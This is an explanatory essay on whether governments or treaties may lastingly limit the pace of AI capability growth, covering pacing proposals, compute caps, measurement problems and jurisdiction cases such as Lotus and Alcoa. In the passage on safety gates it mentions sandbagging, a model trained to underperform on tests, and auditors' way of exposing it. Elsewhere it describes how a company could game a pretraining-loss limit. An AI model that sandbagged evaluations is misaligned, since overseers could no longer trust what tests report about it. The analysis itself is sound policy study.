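# Whether present institutions have a lasting right to set the pace of machine intelligence

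## The dispute and the ideas needed to judge it

A rule on the pace of artificial intelligence limits how fast developers may make AI systems more capable. Most AI law instead governs what people may do with existing systems, and leaves developers free to build a far stronger one next month. In 2026 company heads, researchers and policy writers began to propose pacing rules in earnest. Two questions of political philosophy and law remain unsettled: whether any existing government, company or international body has a right to make such rules, and how long such a right could last.

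The idea reached a wide public on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories on the first day; the think tank IFP later put it above 1,300. The signatories, among them Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capability could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*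 (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, they turned to government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to check that everyone is slowing and to hold all of them to the same rules.

Even if chips had meters, data centres had inspectors, and an agency had a list of thresholds, someone would still have to decide what speed to permit and stop those who exceed it. The signatories did not say who should have this authority, for how long, or why a laboratory in another country or a researcher born in 2040 should treat the decision as binding.

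The question of right arises only when someone slows down somebody else, so a company that slows only itself doesn't raise it. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next, and only its own staff had to comply. Much the same is true of the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI firms signed in September, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary.

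### The technical terms

*Capability* is what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or by the tasks it completes. One common measure is the longest software task a system can finish, with length counted as the time a person would need. IFP estimated that this length doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in 21 months. *Pace* is how fast the capability of the most advanced systems rises. A different test yields a different rate, which matters once penalties depend on it.

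An AI model is the file of numbers that training produces and a computer then runs. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model can drop out of this class without changing, because a better one has appeared, so a rule for "frontier models" covers different systems each year.

*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to produce a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For a language model the usual estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with 100 billion values trained on 10 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Several proposals set their limits in compute because large training runs need large halls of chips, which inspectors can find. But compute is only a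 proxy for capability, and the amount needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If training a model takes 10,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in the same length of time would take only ten chips after a little over six years at the low estimate, or after about twenty months at the high estimate.

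*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each generation may build the next one faster. It is a matter of degree. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that models cannot yet build their successors without people, though they might "in the near future". It also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The evidence had looked thinner in August, when IFP pointed to independent tests that showed no recent speed-up and warned that even full automation of AI research might only keep the existing trend going.

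### The sceptical argument

No author is known to have published the case against a lasting right as a single argument. Reconstructed, it runs:

1. An institution that exists today may govern conduct, and the effects of conduct, within its jurisdiction, meaning the people, places and activities over which it has legal power to make and enforce rules.
2. That power does not entail a power over the rate at which AI capability grows everywhere and for all time.
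3. No other source open to an institution that exists today supplies the wider power.
4. So no such institution has a lasting right to set the pace of capability growth.

Both sides accept premise 1. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues come close to stating it in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), where they write that governments can regulate "only within their borders". They are making a practical complaint about a global race and draw no conclusion about rights.

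Premise 2 is harder to deny than it may look, if we distinguish affecting a rate from having a right to set it. A city council that closes its streets to lorries may reduce foreign lorry makers' sales, but this doesn't give it a right to decide how fast they improve their engines. The same distinction applies to AI, on a larger scale. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that American rules would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If they are right, Congress could slow Chinese AI even though no Chinese laboratory would have a duty to obey it.

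The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Because it is a universal negative, one good counterexample would refute it. Consent is an obvious candidate, since states can bind themselves by treaty much as the six firms bound themselves by signature, but people who refuse to sign, or who are not yet born, have consented to nothing. Expertise is another, since the laboratories know most about the systems, but a mechanic's skill does not entitle him to decide when other people drive. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) appeals to representation, through a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and national governments. The success of such an assembly would not refute premise 3 as worded, because the assembly would be new and the premise concerns only institutions that exist now, but this would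 help the sceptic little. The remaining candidate is the duty to prevent grave harm, which is where the main objection starts.

### The objection from grave harm

This argument too is a reconstruction, although its second premise has named defenders:

1. Institutions have a duty to prevent grave harm.
2. Some rates of capability growth would make it impossible to prevent such harm later.
3. Whoever has a duty has the powers needed to carry it out.
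4. So the duty can justify rules on pace.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 in its general form, and international law has a version of it with its own standard of care. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and its most detailed support comes from Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades each by how easily they could undo it. He grades five "almost impossible" to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient methods of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that act on their own. The reasoning about models is that training one at the frontier may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The largest openly published models fit in about a terabyte, so anyone who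 holds one can copy it, and a government that deleted its copy could hardly prove to a rival that no other copies remained.

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and he mostly grades events. A dangerous model that leaks after ten years of slow work is as hard to recall as one that leaks after two. To draw a conclusion about *rates* of growth from these events, the objector must also claim that slower growth leaves time to build safeguards before the irreversible event, and that people will use the time. Amodei (2026) supplies this step in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on making systems reliably do what people intend. He also says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.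 On his account, the value of a delay therefore depends on what people can learn during it.

Premise 3 is the one a philosopher would attack. A lifeguard's duty to save swimmers in trouble gives her the power to clear the water when the current turns, but not to forbid the town to own boats, even if fewer boats would mean fewer drownings. Similarly, a doctor's duty to heal does not let him operate on an adult who refuses. In response, the objector can either weaken the premise, so that a duty brings only those powers that are necessary and wrong nobody, and then show that pacing rules meet both conditions, or keep the premise strong and accept some alarming powers. The sceptic can also apply the premise in reverse and argue that where an institution lacks the power, it lacks the duty too.

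### Control, permission and authority

Much of the quarrel over premise 3 turns on what "powers" means, since three different things go by that name.

*Control* is the ability to bring something about. A man who parks across a driveway controls whether the car behind him gets out, but nobody thinks this gives him a right to decide. An engineer who can cut the electricity to a data centre controls the training run inside it.

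A *permission to coerce* is a moral liberty to stop someone by force or threat. If a party guest who is too drunk to drive reaches for his car keys, any other guest may take them from him, even if she holds no official position. Her permission ends when he is sober, and it gives her no say in how he drives next week. If she orders him to take a taxi, that may be good advice, but her order does not itself oblige him to take one.

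*Legitimate authority* is a right to rule. When a person or institution has it, their directives themselves give the people addressed a reason or a duty to comply. If a referee sends a player off, the player ought to leave the field even if she thinks the referee misjudged the tackle. Philosophers disagree about whether this right comes from consent, a fair procedure, or the good it does those who obey. They mostly agree that it is limited, as the referee's authority covers only that match and ends at the final whistle.

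Control, permission and authority can each exist without the others. A state that sabotaged a foreign laboratory would show control. If the laboratory was about to release something catastrophic, the state might also have a permission, but it would still have no authority over the people who work there. A parliament can have authority over a company and lose control of it when the company moves abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a related distinction between technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) and institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). They use "authority" to mean a recognised power to call a halt, which leaves open why outsiders should accept the person who holds it.

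*From AGI to ASI (2026)* mentions policy debates in which moratoria and capability caps count as legitimate tools when the evidence of safety is insufficient. "Legitimate" here means that the tools are acceptable, which leaves open who should decide whether to use them.

The sceptic denies that present institutions have lasting authority to set the pace of machine intelligence. The duty to prevent harm most readily supports a permission to intervene, like that of a guest who takes a drunk driver's keys. A pacing rule falls awkwardly between authority and permission, because it applies in advance to thousands of people, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous at the time, and requires them to comply before anyone has physically intervened.

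### Four questions inside one phrase

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes of pacing, "No one knows what that means." Talk of a *right* to set the pace adds to the confusion by treating four questions as one.

A right to set the pace of machine intelligence may mean authority over the companies of one country, every state that signs a treaty, or everyone alive now and in the future.

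A body might regulate what a company does with a finished model, the compute used to build the next one, or the research that people may carry out and publish. Power over the pace of machine intelligence itself would cover all of these, along with methods nobody has invented yet.

*For how long?* A right might run for a fixed number of weeks, or until some test of safety is met, or without end.

A right to set the pace of machine intelligence may or may not be exclusive. Someone who claims an exclusive right claims a right to overrule everyone else who sets a pace. If Congress had such a right and set a waiting period, it would be entitled to stop California from setting a longer one and another country from having none.

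Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. This definition addresses the first two questions and leaves the last two open. Actual and imagined proposals differ on all four. A national law that makes companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one has a narrow reach. An international agreement that caps training compute until experts judge superintelligence safe reaches much further, though it specifies when the cap would end. A body founded today with unamendable power over capability growth everywhere would have the broadest reach on all four questions. No government has proposed such a body, but it is the clearest example of what the sceptic has in mind.

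Even if each of the four questions had only a narrow and a wide answer, the phrase would cover sixteen claims. The sceptical argument as worded applies to only two, the exclusive and shared versions of the claim that is wide on persons, subject matter and time. Few of the people now calling for pacing assert either. The July signatories wrote of an "option to buy time". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to get through what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which implies that the stretch ends. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, comes closer to claiming a lasting right, because it calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and such limits have no obvious end date, however strict they are. Downes (2026), who quotes this call in a comment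 also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, objects that it amounts to no limit at all.

So the two conclusions may be compatible. Even if no present institution has a lasting right to set the pace everywhere, some institution might still be permitted to slow some developers for a time to prevent a catastrophe. Similarly, a fire brigade may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading without gaining the right to decide how fast the town builds from then on. The case is harder if the danger lasts as long as capability can still grow. The institution's temporary permission would then be renewed again and again, and may become hard to distinguish from a lasting right to set the pace.

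## First, state what rule is proposed, for whom and for how long

The wording of the rule determines whether a temporary permission to slow AI companies becomes a lasting right. Nobody can judge that wording until the drafter has specified what inspectors will measure, who must comply, where they must comply, and how long the rule will last.

Whether a rule is justified can depend on what it limits, whom it binds and how long it lasts. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Under a limit on pretraining loss, a company that went from GPT-4o to o3 would have made almost no measured progress, but it might have broken a limit on capability. A rule for companies that spend over a billion dollars a year on AI research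 binds a handful of firms, while the same rule addressed to "any person" also binds a doctoral student with a rented chip. "American AI" could mean AI from companies with headquarters in the United States, from data centres on its soil, or from anyone with customers there. And if an agency may lengthen a 60-day wait at will, the wait could last ten years.

People who design pacing schemes tend to ask about other things. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks whether a proposal is conditional, what safeguards it requires, which inputs to AI research it restricts, and what must be verified to enforce it. An engineer could answer all four questions without knowing who has to obey the rule.

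### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht divides pacing rules into three kinds. Input limits reduce the resources, chiefly compute, used to improve AI. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they develop further. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed in a given period. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would combine all three in sequence. He also distinguishes pacing from safety law in general, since a government could slow developers without telling them how to make a model safe.

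Input limits are the easiest to measure, because a computer can log what each chip does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company records every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the user and the data. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. It then publishes each group's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. In the paper's illustration of an unrestrained company, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers.

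The weakest part of the rule is how it separates work that improves capability from other work. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety, but they concede that they have no crisp definition. A company can mislabel its research or move it to another firm's chips. It could also pay an outside firm to generate training data, or train on its customers' conversations, and Lifland and colleagues would make companies promise to do neither. Dean and Larsen judge that simple logging would fail against determined cheating, and that extra measures could bring the error down to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%.

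A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research can also fail to reduce that research, even when companies report honestly. Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its chips to 15%, then grows until it owns 4.3 times as many chips. It can then legally do as much capabilities research as before.

With a safety gate, officials rely on a judgement rather than a count. Lifland and colleagues would ideally have outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the risk each company creates, and have the government set a ceiling on it. Companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates. A company could also train a model to underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging, although auditors can often expose this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether a hidden ability appears. Lifland and colleagues also warn that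 a hostile government could punish a disfavoured company more easily through its risk score than through a compute limit, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

How much a gate slows companies depends on how hard its test is to pass. If they can pass in a day, it barely slows them, and if nobody knows how to pass, it amounts to a ban. The effect also depends on where the gate is placed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. A gate at that point keeps a model from the public, but the company could still use that model to build the next one.

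A speed limit on AI progress needs a way to measure that progress. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A statute that allowed progress "no faster than the historical rate" would therefore permit nearly twice the speed if legislators took the baseline from after that month rather than before it.

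Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss instead. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the idea, companies would adopt common limits on loss and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a milestone, which makes it a speed limit with a gate attached. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is

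L = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

where n is the number of word-pieces in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word-piece that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Many researchers quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power L: a model that gave every correct word-piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how a company could cheat by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model gives a probability of zero to any word-piece containing a Z. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, which puts it within the limit despite its capability. Any auditor would notice that, but a company might instead change how its software splits text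 into word-pieces, or train the model for a goal other than predicting the next word-piece, and then it becomes unclear what counts as cheating.

Companies may be able to get around the limit without cheating, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to that stage. He also reports Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned lawmakers that laws based on the scale of pretraining become less effective as companies turn to models that reason at length when they answer.

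Leicht's three kinds of rule differ mainly in what an inspector checks. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that any rule that slows development must either cut an input or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. If so, a speed limit requires developers to cut inputs until the measured speed falls to the limit, and whoever enforces it also needs some control over those inputs.

### The American proposals

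The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause, which would make companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. A company that saw the pause coming could stockpile training data, but it could not train a frontier model during the pause.

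The next, looser option would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. "Transparent" means that the company publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code. Regulators would not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because a company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its rivals. Lifland and colleagues would start the safety share at around 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

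A proposed alternative to these shares is a lag, under which only models that finished training at least nine months ago would be allowed to help with AI research. The last option is a ceiling on risk, for example 1% existential risk per month.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag from a freeze, which are easy to confuse. Under a nine-month lag, the permitted model improves over time, whereas under a freeze, officials set a fixed capability level above which no model may do AI research. The two rules could affect a company in the same way on the first day but very differently five years later.

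By November the group favoured capping the share of compute used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean expect a burst of growth once AI automates AI research, and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay it by about a year. They doubt a year is enough, and would use it to set up a more durable regime.

In his first essay, in September, Dario Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that democracies and their companies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He gave no specific speed, and said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November he listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.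 He again rejected a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

The proposed speed limit is a legal waiting period during which companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

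The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers those 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where the company can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days. He considers even this estimate generous, because he assumes that nothing advances during the waits and that as many as six generations remain. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance of delay unconditionally.

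Simulations give an even shorter delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulate waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days, compared with the 360 days that Häggström's multiplication would give. During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Both sets of results rest on the same group's model, so they don't confirm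 one another, and both have wide error bars. But in both, the delay from the legal wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei argued for in September.

Lifland also made the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into ten small ones, none of them significant.

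A bill introduced in California in December 2026, SB 27, would close much of that gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that a waiting period would start when a developer last changed a model's weights, the adjustable values inside it. Until the period ended, the developer could train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill would also cap the share of compute for such research, and both rules would take effect on 1 April 2027. They would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

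### The treaty draft of November 2025

Barnett co-wrote the best-known international proposal with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would immediately rule out training runs as large as some already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

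To enforce the cap, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and university laboratories as well as large companies.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could otherwise make AI more capable even if every training run stayed under the cap. The restrictions cover work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that would undermine verification, such as methods that make hidden training easier. Inspectors can count chips, but to monitor research the coalition would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar means.

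The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and the aim is to include every country. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues present their draft as a way to put a 2025 public statement into practice. Its signatories wanted a prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached consensus and how much public support counted as strong. The parties could change the compute thresholds while the agreement was in force, and the arithmetic of a fixed cap means they would soon have to consider doing so.

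### What a fixed compute cap permits

Better algorithms steadily loosen a fixed cap on training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a run at a fixed cap C is worth, after t years,

E(t) = C × gᵗ

in the compute of the starting year. Engineers call this *effective compute*. With g = 3, a cap that nobody has touched permits three times as much effective compute after one year, nine times after two and 3⁵ = 243 times after five. DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as the draft treaty allows, so at this rate a lawful run would match it after about 15 months.

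Officials would have to divide the cap by three every year to keep capability constant. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, below the level at which the draft treaty requires any approval today.

Three is the low end of Barnett's range, and the results depend heavily on the choice:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute at a fixed cap after 2 years | After 5 years | Time until a cap of 10²⁴ would have to be 10²² |
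|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 100,000 times | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 778 million times | 13 to 14 months |

The bottom row extends a very high rate far beyond the period it comes from, so it should not be read as a five-year forecast. Recent evidence suggests that a g of three may be too low. Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss curve over the past year or so, and Epoch AI found faster growth in its index. But both measures also reflect larger training runs, so neither gives a new value for g. A cap would also affect g, because researchers find many improvements through large experiments, which a cap would make rarer. AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect by finding improvements faster. Three is best treated as a cautious assumption, and even that value is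 high enough to cause problems for a fixed cap.

The same problem would soon extend to small clusters. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves outside monitored sites has 16 H100s. Each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in efficient training, so the cluster would need about two years for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week for 10²². At the threefold rate, a little over four years from now it could train in a week a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

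One way for officials to keep AI capability from rising is to keep lowering the cap on computing power. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect any fixed threshold to go out of date soon, and propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, guided by capability tests. Each reduction would bring smaller users under the rule. It would first cover a few companies with large data centres, then universities, start-ups and eventually hobbyists.

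Alternatively, they can stop g from growing by restricting research. An improvement in algorithms may be a page of mathematics or an afternoon's idea, and it works equally well in a country that has signed no agreement. A state can limit a factory's smoke without forbidding engineers elsewhere to publish a better furnace design. But an authority that must hold the growth of the world's AI capability to a set rate has to restrict such publications, because a better design anywhere raises the rate. Its power must cover ideas as well as chips, and people who merely discover something as well as those who cause harm.

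A fixed cap still slows developers, because without it they would gain from larger runs as well as from better algorithms. A short rule also doesn't need to control ideas. Under a one-year cap, better algorithms would still bring a threefold gain at the cautious estimate, and a legislature may well accept that in order to leave researchers alone. The wide power to control ideas becomes necessary only when someone claims to fix the rate of all growth for a long time.

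A long cap without research limits also becomes harder to end. Larsen and colleagues warn of *overhang*, progress in algorithms that companies have made but cannot yet use. Thieves may steal this progress, and if the rule lapses, companies can catch up very fast. After five years at g = 3, a company that returned to the run sizes of the first year would gain a factor of 243 almost at once. Officials could cite that jump as a reason to renew the cap, and the jump would grow with every renewal. Larsen and colleagues don't think this rules out temporary limits, because the time gained may outweigh the later rush and officials may lift a limit gradually.

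### The three test cases

Three rules, chosen to fill in the four blanks very differently, serve as test cases from here on.

| | The waiting-period law | The compute treaty | The permanent pacing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variable** | Days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one: 60 to 90 at first | Training compute, capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, and some AI research | The rate of capability growth, by any method |
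| **Addressees** | Companies that develop frontier models | States that join, and through them everyone who trains models or does restricted research | Everyone, including people not yet born |
| **Territory** | One country | The member states, with pressure on the rest | Everywhere |
| **Duration** | Until the legislature changes or repeals the law | Until superintelligence is judged safe | For ever, with no power to amend |

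The waiting-period law follows Amodei's proposal but is enacted by a national legislature. It restricts one use of one class of models, so companies can still train larger models and researchers can still publish. An agency with discretion to extend the wait could make it much longer, so the law is easier to defend if it sets a maximum.

The compute treaty follows the proposal by Scher and colleagues. The case includes the proposal's research restrictions because capability would still rise under a treaty that only capped compute, as the table of effective compute shows.

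The permanent pacing authority is hypothetical. Unlike the waiting-period law, it would have to restrict researchers' freedom to publish in order to keep growth at the rate it chose.

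## Check what power over a territory and its effects allows

A legislature needs a legal ground for applying a pacing rule to the people it covers, and international law recognises several. Under the *territorial principle*, a state may regulate what happens on its soil, whoever does it, so American law governs a Chinese company that trains a model in Virginia. Under the *nationality principle*, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so Congress could restrict a training run that an American company carries out in Norway. Under the *effects principle*, a state may even regulate what foreigners do abroad if it has substantial effects at home.

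Few people dispute that a government may regulate what happens in its territory. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that New York has barred large new data centres for up to a year while it writes rules to protect its environment and electricity grid. The ban may slow AI a little by limiting compute, but New York needs no special power over AI to decide what companies may build there.

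### Lotus, Alcoa and the limits on effects

The leading case on how far a state's law may reach beyond its territory arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try its officers for a collision, and that Turkey had to point to a rule permitting the trial.

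The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The majority held that France had to point to a rule forbidding the trial, because a court may not presume restrictions on a state's independence, and it found no such rule. Demons was on a French ship when he made his mistake, but it took effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory.

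The same judgment forbids a state from exercising power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try Demons because he had landed in Turkey, but it could not have sent police to fetch him from Marseille. Similarly, Congress might declare a training run in Shenzhen illegal, but American inspectors could not enter the data centre unless China agreed. States later reversed the result for collisions by treaty, so only the flag state or the accused's own state may now prosecute.

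The American case *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), known as *Alcoa*, extended the effects principle to economic regulation. Aluminium producers from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Canada had formed a Swiss company, the Alliance, to limit their output. From 1936 a member that produced more than its quota had to pay royalties to the Alliance, and exports to the United States counted towards the quota. Judge Learned Hand held that American antitrust law applied to this agreement, although foreigners had made it abroad, because they intended it to affect imports into the United States and it did.

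Hand also saw that this reasoning could reach very far, since almost any cut in supply abroad has some effect in a country that trades with the rest of the world. He assumed that Congress had not meant to outlaw foreign agreements whose makers intended no such effect, because doing so would cause diplomatic trouble. Although the Alliance was a scheme to slow production, his ruling concerned agreements that affected American imports, and he did not claim that an American court could decide how much aluminium Canadians should smelt.

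Other governments resented *Alcoa*, and American lawmakers and courts narrowed it. Since 1982, a federal statute has limited antitrust law's reach over most foreign conduct to cases where the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" in the United States. Some courts added a reasonableness test, weighing the American interest against the other state's interests and considering the strength of the links to each. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), which concerned a worldwide vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court refused to apply American law to buyers' losses abroad that did not depend on the cartel's effects in the United States. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars that restates the law, wrote in 2018 that international law requires a genuine connection between a state and what it regulates.

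These limits pose little difficulty when an AI system abroad has already hurt people at home. If a foreign company's model empties bank accounts in Ohio, the effect is direct and substantial, and the company could probably have foreseen it. A training run is a harder case because it has so far produced only a risk. American courts have upheld charges over drug shipments that never arrived, but those smugglers intended the drugs to reach the United States. A laboratory that may lose control of its model does not intend the resulting harm. Under another basis for jurisdiction, the *protective principle*, a state can punish foreigners who counterfeit its currency or spy on it from abroad, but these acts are also deliberate. No international court has said how likely a catastrophe must be before it counts as a substantial effect.

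The state where the laboratory is located has an obligation not to let harm cross its borders. That obligation may give a neighbouring state grounds for complaint, but it doesn't give that state the power to regulate the laboratory.

### How European law reaches foreign developers

The European Union avoids most of this difficulty by regulating access to its market. Under the AI Act of 2024, any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must follow the Act's rules for such models, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to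 withdraw the model from the market.

The fine depends on worldwide turnover, but its legal basis is local because the company chose to offer its model in Europe. In this respect, the Act relies less on the effects principle than *Alcoa* did.

Some of the Act's duties apply to training. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A laboratory in Texas therefore appears to fall outside the Act if it trains a model, releases it to nobody and uses it only to build a successor, which is the activity Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow.

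### Whether an American state may regulate training

In the United States, the same dispute has arisen between the fifty states and Congress. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that a state's authority ends at its border, however large its economy (Frazier, 2025). A laboratory cannot afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rules on training change the model for everyone. People in other states then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. Frazier concludes that states should police harms where people use AI, and that the federal government should govern the "direction and pace" of AI advances.

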